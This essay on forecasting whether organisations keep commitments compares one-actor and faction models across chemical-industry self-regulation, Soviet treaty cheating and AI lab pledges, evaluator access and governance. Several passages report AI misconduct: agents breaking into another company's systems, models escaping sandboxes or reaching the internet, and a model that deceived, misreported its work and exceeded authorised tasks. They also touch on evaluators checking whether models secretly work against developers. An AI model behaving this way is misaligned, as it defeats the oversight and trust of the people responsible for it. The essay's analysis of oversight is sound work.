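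The American chemical industry provides something closer to a test. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%, partly because of the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have met one waste-reduction requirement by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

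King and Lenox used the emissions that factories had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. Their data cover 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than their competitors when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But few firms joined or left during those years, so this second comparison relied on few cases. The study is fairly good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down. The industry's total toxicity-weighted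 emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a forecaster who looked only at members' falling emissions would have thought the programme a success.

Free-riding explains these results without any internal factions. A dirty company joins for the good name, does nothing and leaves the others to protect the industry's reputation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) analyses the programme largely in these terms. Decoupling would produce the same numbers if head offices were sincere but their plants ignored the codes. King and Lenox say the failure might come from deception or naivety, and emissions data can't distinguish the two. They cite a study of 16 facilities in which the programme had most influence at firms that already had some environmental programme. We would expect this if the codes gave an existing department a new argument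 for its budget, but the sample is small, and those firms may just have been better run.

For a forecast about one company, the difference matters mostly for the remedy. A free-rider needs a penalty, whereas a sincere head office might need only a manager with money and authority over the plants. An outside check helps in both cases. The nuclear power industry's own safety body twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. By 2002, the chemical industry said it had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later argued that successful programmes tend to have impartial checks and some outside threat behind them.

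### When part of the organisation works against the promise

Governments usually keep their international commitments, partly because they avoid joining agreements they don't intend to keep. Joining can also help an agreement's domestic supporters campaign for it. But Duck of Minerva's *International institutions mobilize* (2013) discusses a working paper by Stephen Chaudoin in which those who stand to lose from compliance also mobilise. A lab's launch team may ignore a testing pledge for months and start fighting it only when the first test threatens to delay a launch. A lack of opposition at signing is therefore weak evidence that there will be none later.

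The Soviet biological weapons programme looks at first like an extreme case of one part of a government undoing another's promise. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but provides for no inspections. Over the following years it greatly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat.

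Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, recalled that the armed forces had opposed any such treaty, while the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted one for propaganda. The generals replied that the country might as well sign, since nobody would be able to check. The party leadership authorised the programme, and military and industrial officials ran it. Many of the diplomats who defended the Soviet record abroad seem not to have known about it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the work. The British and American governments confronted Moscow in May 1990, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

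Deliberate cheating explains most of this. The Soviet leaders saw a military advantage and little risk of getting caught, so they signed the treaty and cheated. A model that treated the government as a single actor and assumed a low chance of detection would have predicted this. The soldiers and scientists were carrying out the government's policy, even though it contradicted the government's treaty. Splitting the Soviet government into factions helps mainly with interpreting evidence. A Western analyst could have interviewed a dozen sincere diplomats and learned almost nothing about compliance, because the diplomats didn't know about the programme. A single defector from inside it was far more informative. The same caution applies when a lab's policy staff give assurances about what its training teams are doing.

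### Terms meant to bind the next coalition

Leaders who expect to lose power, or don't trust their own future judgement, can try to make a promise hard to reverse. *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (2010) argues that more than a hundred states joined a court that can prosecute their own citizens because joining helped them bind themselves. Inside a lab, leaders usually do this by giving some group a resource that a later leader would have to take away.

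| Term | Whom it strengthens | How a later coalition can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved budget | The team that does the work | Delay the money, or charge ordinary work to it |
| Board committee | Directors willing to question the chief executive | Replace its members, or filter what they receive |
| Outside auditor | Staff whose warnings their managers ignored | Narrow the scope, or hire someone gentler next year |
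| Embedded evaluators | Safety staff with evidence to show | Restrict whom they meet, or let the contract lapse |
| Whistleblower protection | Any employee who knows of a breach | Dismiss the person on other grounds, or share less with staff |
| Statute | The legal department and outside regulators | Lobby for repeal, or for weak enforcement |

A reserved budget protects a safety commitment from neglect better than from leaders who oppose it. If the testing engineers have their own computing power, nobody has to remember to allocate it each month, but a new chief executive can still cancel the arrangement. The lab may also never deliver the share it promised, as reportedly happened with OpenAI's Superalignment team.

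A statute is much harder for a lab to reverse, since a change of chief executive does not repeal it, but its survival depends on a coalition in the legislature. It may also require less than its supporters hoped. For state audit legislation such as Illinois's Senate Bill 315, a forecaster should check who chooses the auditor, who sees the report and what happens after a bad one. If the company chooses the auditor and a bad report has no consequences, the company can obey the law fully without changing what its product division does.

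It helps to estimate a term's effect on a particular failure. In the race example, a board committee that made half of all successors keep the pledge would save the pact. The same committee would not help engineers who had no time to prepare a model, unless it noticed the problem and found them the time.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor the capabilities and behaviour of their most advanced models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, engage an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign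 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The board committee could do the most to change the balance of power inside a company, because it receives reports directly from the internal teams and the auditors. If the chief executive ignored a safety team's warnings, the team could take them to the committee. How much this helps depends on who can replace the directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so a committee would probably struggle to survive if he opposed it.

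The outside auditor's influence will also vary from company to company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, so a company can choose a demanding audit or one that merely lets it say it was audited. Even a determined auditor may miss important problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test setting.

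Little of the accord had fallen due by early December. On 3 December officials met the companies and set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists from a White House statement. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made a looser promise about their board committees, which they "will aim" to have meet by the same day.

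These dates make the accord much easier to forecast. Hiring an auditor is cheap and visible, and no company will want to be the only one without an auditor, so the chance that any one of them meets the date is probably high. But if each of the six independently had a 90% chance, the chance that all six would meet it would be only 53%. Whether an auditor's finding will delay a release needs a separate forecast, and that chance should be much lower because a delay would hurt a product division.

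The government's position could also change. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that in June the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release, and describes the September accord as a move in the other direction. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October. The accord's signatories accept that its terms may eventually belong in law, and a statute would be harder for the next administration to drop than an accord with only moral force.

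### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The promises followed several incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the pledges work as described, they could help with the problem of hidden changes in the race game, because a rival could learn of a new policy from evaluators who had watched it take effect.

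On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

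The right to publish matters most here, because it gives Anthropic's safety staff an ally whom their managers can't silence. METR has already shown that it will use such a right. It concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. But Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

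Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological risks, needs approval to publish. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting company, for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the partners who manage the account may be reluctant to risk it. If Anthropic's leadership changed, the new leaders could easily weaken the arrangement without formally ending it by replacing METR with a friendlier firm. Voluntary access can also lapse for a single model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong,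 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR and three other assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and sets out their terms:

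- Apollo has a team of six for four months, looking at whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which models learn from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.
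- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which is what a forecaster would most like to know. The limits on talking to staff matter nearly as much. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who had seen a launch team cut a test short could hardly tell an assessor without the company finding out. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams.

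OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and the company is giving them access to unreleased models and training data that outsiders seldom see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presents the assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. The assessments probably do satisfy the accord, which mentions only an auditor or evaluator, but they fall well short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access.

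Outsiders can't easily tell whether Altman retreated from his promise or other people at OpenAI narrowed it. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom the company fired in October, says he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why there was any negotiation, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. His account is equally consistent with Altman being sincere while legal and security staff protected the company in their usual way, and with Altman making a popular promise and leaving others to narrow it. Altman could probably have overruled his staff, so after two months the explanation that treats OpenAI as a single actor deserves at least as much weight as the one that treats it as divided.

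Balesni's dismissal shows how limited whistleblower protection can be in practice, because a law against retaliation helps only if employees can show why they were punished. OpenAI told CNBC that it had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Balesni and one of the others believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make them less useful to evaluators even if OpenAI is right about the firings.

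Apollo's four months will end in the spring of 2027, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment early that year, with broader access and lasting about eight weeks. The terms of those renewals would help forecasters judge whether OpenAI will give evaluators the access Altman described. It would also help to know whether assessors can talk to staff in private, which METR asked developers in October to allow.

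## What the record of AI labs shows

AI labs have made and dropped enough promises since 2018 to allow a rough comparison of one-actor and faction models. A fair comparison uses only what an outsider could have known before each outcome. But whoever writes the two forecasts already knows the outcome, and will probably favour the model they prefer. The well-known cases are also a biased sample, because nobody keeps a list of the staff protests that achieved nothing.

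### Google and military work

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The news site Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March 2018. A forecaster who treated Google as a single actor would then have expected it to renew the contract, since the company wanted more government business and its cloud division was well behind Amazon's and Microsoft's.

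A forecaster modelling factions would have started with the engineers, who were hard to replace and had offers from rivals. By April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw Google from the project. The number later reached about 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned. The signatories were only about 5% of the parent company's 85,000 staff, so a forecaster who just counted them would have underestimated their influence. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told employees that the company would not renew the contract. A week later Pichai published AI principles that included a promise not to design AI for weapons.

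The faction model does better here, but the concession cost Google little. Google told its staff that the contract was worth $9 million, less than 0.01% of its parent company's 2017 revenue. Leaked emails suggested that it might grow to $250 million a year, which would still have been only about 0.2% of that revenue. A single actor that cared only about profit might also have given up that much to keep its engineers happy, if it knew they were unhappy.

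Google removed the weapons promise on 4 February 2025. Both models would have forecast this eventually. In the one-actor account, military work had become more valuable and rivals were taking it, since Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had opened their models to American defence work during 2024. In the faction account, the staff had lost much of their power. Google had dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the new principles partly by global competition over AI. That explanation fits the one-actor account, but executives would also give it after winning an internal argument.

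Neither model could have predicted when the promise would be removed. It lasted six years and eight months. A forecaster who assumed a 10% chance of removal each year would have given it about an even chance of lasting that long.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 16 November 2023, the day before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, hardly anyone outside the company would have put the chance of him losing his job that week above 1%. OpenAI was having an excellent year and was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. A company with a single set of aims does not normally dismiss its chief executive when it is doing so well.

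A forecaster using a faction model would have looked at the nonprofit board, which had no duty to put investors first. Three of its nine directors had left earlier in the year without being replaced. Altman and his ally Greg Brockman held two of the remaining six seats, so the other four could remove him if they all agreed. This public information might have justified raising the forecast from 1% to 3% or 5%. The event would still have seemed very unlikely, and the improvement would be detectable only over many such forecasts. On 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

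More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. One signatory was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Once the letter appeared, a forecaster using a faction model that included the staff would have considered Altman's return very likely. But a forecaster who considered only financial interests would have reached the same conclusion, because Microsoft wanted stability and the employees stood to lose their share sale. Staff and investors wanted the same outcome, so the case can't show which group's support was necessary.

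A conflict between safety and profit also explains the dismissal poorly. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they worried about product safety or the pace of development. A forecaster who had divided the lab into a safety camp and a commercial camp might have predicted correctly, but partly for the wrong reason.

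Fortune (2026) reports that Altman selected the current board. It quotes Fried, a critic of the company's governance, who argues that the current directors are hardly more constrained than the 2023 directors were, though he doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon. If he is right, the board is unlikely to dismiss Altman again because of who its directors are, and forecasters should watch for new directors.

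### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise was public and gave a figure, and a co-founder, Sutskever, co-led the team. A forecaster who treated OpenAI as a single actor would reasonably have put the chance of the company keeping its promise at 70% or more.

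A forecaster using a faction model would have looked at who approved the team's requests for chips each month and who else wanted them. The product teams wanted them because ChatGPT was growing quickly. The team's influence also depended heavily on Sutskever, who largely withdrew from the company after the failed dismissal. By early 2024, these facts would have justified a forecast well below 50%.

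Sutskever and the team's other leader, Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, citing about half a dozen sources, reported that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that it never came close to receiving 20%.

Part of the trouble was the promise's vague wording, which made it easier for leaders to refuse requests without admitting that they had changed the policy. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The promise could have meant giving the team 20 units in total by the middle of 2027, which is 5 a year on an even schedule, or it could have meant 20 units every year. A team that had received 5 units after a year would have been on schedule under the first reading and 15 units short under the second.

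The remaining explanation is that OpenAI was a single actor that changed its mind. Chips became more valuable to it than it had expected, and it used them for products. Still, a forecaster who knew how the company allocated chips could have predicted the failure months before the departures.

### Sixteen companies, one rubric

Single cases can't show how well companies keep their promises in general. The closest thing to a survey is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the eight commitments that 15 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and that Apple joined in 2024. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting on risks. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored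 every company on each one, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

The 16 companies scored 53.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was about 17%. The results section gives 22.9%, but the average could be at most 20.8% if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. Two scorers working independently initially agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores.

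A low score may mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work and published nothing. Most of the commitments didn't require publication, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. A high score doesn't always mean that a company did the work, either. Companies did best on marking AI-generated images and audio, partly because those without models that generate images or audio passed automatically.

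The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Based on the published averages and spreads, membership alone accounts for about three-quarters of the variance in scores. Members are mostly large companies that build the models the commitments were written for. A model that treated each company as a single actor with its own costs and line of business would therefore predict most of the differences without any internal factions. The scores are not evidence that the gap between OpenAI and Apple comes from the strength of their safety teams.

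The indicator closest to measuring internal power was whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed. Inflection scored 36.7% overall, and OpenAI came first despite failing this indicator. One indicator based on company documents is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that empowered safety teams produce high scores.

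Evidence of factions would have to come from changes within one company over time. For example, a company's record on testing might improve after its head of testing joined the executive committee, while its business and its rivals stayed the same. Differences in how well a company keeps its various promises are less helpful, because a unified company would also keep the easiest ones first. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

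### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

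A model that treats each lab as a single actor would have forecast this fairly well. In the game between two labs, a lab that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result, and none of Anthropic's main rivals had made a matching promise that Anthropic could rely on. Keeping the pledge required little sacrifice while the models were far from the danger levels it described, but more as they approached those levels.

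A forecaster using a faction model would probably have done worse, because they would have looked for a change in the governing coalition, and there was no obvious one. Dario Amodei was still chief executive, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes the seven co-founders as united five years after they started the company. A defender of the faction model could say that the commercial staff had gained influence out of public view, but would need evidence of this from before February. The policy change also doesn't show that the leaders had stopped making sacrifices for their principles, since Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon that year over the military use of its models. They may just have decided that pausing alone would achieve little.

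In July more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Staff pressure may explain the endorsements, but endorsing a letter required no sacrifice, and leaders had their own reasons to talk about slowing down because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month. On 12 September Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his argument that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Given the similar titles, the letter may well have influenced him, or he and the signatories may have held the same view all along.

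Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing helps to separate these possibilities. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That matches the February policy. A single actor that would cooperate if others did, and otherwise keep racing, would have dropped the pledge, endorsed the letter and published the essay. The letter may have changed the timing or the tone, but a forecaster doesn't need it to explain what Anthropic did.

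On the day of the listing, Amodei's commitment sounded less conditional. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised to pace training and deployment for as long as necessary and not to give in to business or political pressure. If Anthropic delays a model while its rivals continue, that will be evidence against the view that its commitment is conditional.

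### Brockman's donation

In August 2025 Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees that supports candidates opposed to strict AI rules. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* (2025) reports that it started with more than $100 million, from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million and planned to give another $25 million. A year later Altman publicly agreed with Amodei that AI development should slow down, while the group continued to oppose state regulation.

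A one-actor model does not easily account for OpenAI's chief executive and president apparently pursuing opposite aims. A forecaster using one could treat Altman's statements as public relations and the money as the real policy, and would then have forecast that the second $25 million would arrive. A forecaster using a faction model would have given more weight to the employees. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May 2026 at which staff pressed the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to clarify the company's links to the group. On 1 June OpenAI published a statement saying that it neither directed the group nor had visibility into its operations.

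The Brockmans had withdrawn the second donation by September. Brockman's stated reason, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026), was that the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI. Hindustan Times attributes the decision to sharp opposition from staff. Because his own explanation also points to the staff, this is one of the clearer cases of employees changing a decision.

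However, it changed very little outthe company. The first $25 million was already spent or available to spend, and Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) found that the group was active in October in at least 48 congressional races. Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders had given a combined $50 million. Someone forecasting the fate of state AI laws would hardly have needed to revise the forecast.

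Altman and Brockman may not have disagreed. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework for AI, and one of the candidates it backs supports a federal law that would block state rules. A company that wanted one fairly light federal law could call for regulation in Washington and oppose it in the states without contradicting itself. It is also unclear how far OpenAI was involved in the donation. The company calls the donation personal, but the head of a nonprofit affiliated with the group told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Both OpenAI and Leading the Future deny this. Lehane had advised on setting up the group and says he is no longer involved.

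### OpenAI holds back a model

Before July 2026, a forecaster who modelled OpenAI as a single actor in a race would have thought it unlikely to stop training its best models twice within three months. OpenAI did so in August and September. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the first pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran, and reports that the company moved resources towards safety. The second pause came after an agent used a configuration error to reach the internet.

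By August, though, the one-actor model needed only one more input, the attack by a lab's agents on another company. A lab in that position faces lawsuits, investigations and the risk of a worse accident, and stopping for a while may be the least harmful response for it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI also restarted training on 1 October, less than two weeks after the September incident, having cut its training systems off from the internet and set teams of agents to try to break out of them. A faction model would have made the timing depend on when the security staff were satisfied, but no outsider could have observed that.

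The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative because OpenAI gave up more by making it. The company had planned to release the model in October and announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that it "didn't quite meet the bar". On 18 November the company was still citing Astra as a model it was holding back.

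The delay does not by itself show that the safety team now has a veto. A faction model that gave the team one would have put the chance of a delay fairly high once the test results were in, but an agent that misreports its work and uses tools without permission is also a bad product that many customers would not want. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, so withholding it meant some loss, though a limited one because customers could still use the predecessor. A chief executive who had just called for a slower pace would also have found it awkward to overrule his head of safety the same month.

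OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that each stage of a model's development requires a safety review. An internal advisory group may review the resulting decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This doesn't show whose view would have prevailed if the product staff had wanted to release Astra and the safety staff had not. A better test would be a model that customers badly want and that passes every commercial check, but that the safety staff oppose.

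### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. Its public shareholders can do very little to influence the company, and a faction model starts from that fact. A simple one-actor forecast would be that the company will now care more about profit because it has those shareholders to please.

Before the listing, the founders had no extra votes and fairly small stakes. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* cites a report that Amodei owned about 2%. The company also had a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trust's original power to elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The new arrangement, set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1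 Registration Statement* (2026), divides control as follows:

| Group | What it controls | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | Has no general vote and can't itself dismiss the chief executive |
| Seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | Lose this power if too few of them remain |
| Other employees | Votes on a few specified matters | No general vote from these shares |
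| Public shareholders | 49.9% of general votes | Can't outvote the founders |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost nothing | Can vote only where the law requires it |

The listing therefore took general votes away from investors and gave them to the founders, who together own only about a tenth of the company. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven can direct the founders' vote. If they can't agree, their votes split the way the public's do (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). With seven members, a yes-or-no question can't end in a tie unless somebody abstains. A departure would make ties possible without an abstention, and if the remaining six split three against three, the public shareholders would decide.

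Once fewer than three founders remain, their special share disappears after 90 days followed by a transition of 450 days, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Until then, the trust may be weaker than the table suggests, since Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. If the founders and employees wanted to drop a safety commitment that the trust wanted to keep, a forecaster should probably expect the founders and employees to prevail.

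Investors have other kinds of influence. Many employees own shares and may dislike a decision that halves the shares' value. Anthropic has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's count, nearly four times the cash it held plus what it raised in the listing. If those contracts are binding regardless of what Anthropic trains, a long pause would be extremely expensive, even though suppliers have no vote.

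It is much too early to say which forecast was better, because in its first weeks as a listed company Anthropic has faced no public choice between a large sum of money and a safety commitment. Judging by the control map, a founder's departure, or a dispute between the founders and the trust over a director, should change a forecast more than a fall in the share price.

### When insiders changed the outcome

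These cases contain about ten forecastable outcomes. A faction model would have done clearly better than a one-actor model on three: the end of Google's Maven contract, Altman's dismissal and OpenAI's failure to deliver the computing power. It would probably also have done better on Brockman's second donation. The one-actor model would have done better on Anthropic's pause pledge. For the other five or so, including the removal of Google's weapons promise and the shelving of Astra, competition or the chief executive's own view explains the result about as well as internal conflict does. Ten outcomes chosen in hindsight are far too few to estimate either model's success rate.

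Staff got their way when leaders had little to lose by giving in, as with Maven and the donation, or when nearly everyone threatened to leave at once and another company was ready to hire them. OpenAI's employees won through a mass threat to leave in 2023, in a dispute over who should run the company. No staff have yet won that way over a safety commitment, and it would be harder because employees who own shares would be putting their own wealth at risk.

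Safety teams have done badly when they needed something that product teams also wanted. The Superalignment team needed chips every month and depended on others to approve them. The staff who tested Astra needed only to report a result, while the company was under investigation and its leaders had promised to be careful. A forecaster should therefore expect more from a safety team that can stop a release by reporting a failed test than from one that has to keep asking for resources.

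The influence of boards and investors is harder to judge. OpenAI's board changed the outcome for five days before people outside the board forced a reversal. Investors have mostly wanted the same thing as the chief executive or the staff, so their influence can't be isolated, and most of the cases are consistent with labs simply maximising profit. The strongest evidence against that explanation would be a lab giving up something commercially valuable because its own people insisted, while its rivals carried on. Astra comes closest, but OpenAI may simply have been declining to sell a defective product.

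## What the record of governments shows

Most of the people who carry out a lab's promise answer to the same chief executive. A government's promise can depend on one department to negotiate it, another to test the models and a third to give companies orders, and the only person above all three may be a president who is busy with a war or an election. Quarrels are therefore easier to find inside governments than inside labs. American officials described many of theirs to reporters in 2026, but it is much harder to show that a quarrel changed what the government did.

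### Who tests, who gives orders and who negotiates

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of the obstacles to American-Chinese talks on AI, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. Few officials have both the knowledge to test an advanced model and the authority to give a company orders.

In the United States, most of the testing knowledge is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI voluntarily let CAISI examine their models, but it can't stop a release. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, knows most about hacking. Under *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation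 and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to need special handling. Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security lead the design of the tests, and they only have to consult Commerce, which houses CAISI.

In China, the Cyberspace Administration clears generative AI services before companies can offer them to the public, which gives it more formal power over releases than any American agency has. But it mainly controls online content. Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory do the work closest to CAISI's. Several belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that does no testing itself.

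| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test models | CAISI, the NSA, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
| Give companies orders | Commerce, through export controls; Defense, through its contracts | Cyberspace Administration, police and state security ministries, planning and industry bodies |
| Negotiate abroad | Treasury, State Department | Foreign ministry, commerce ministry, Vice Premier He Lifeng |

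The Treasury happens to be in the bottom row because of personality and timing. Trump had put his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in charge of trade talks with China, and the AI talks grew out of those. Bessent has also long been interested in AI, though he has only a small staff to work on it.

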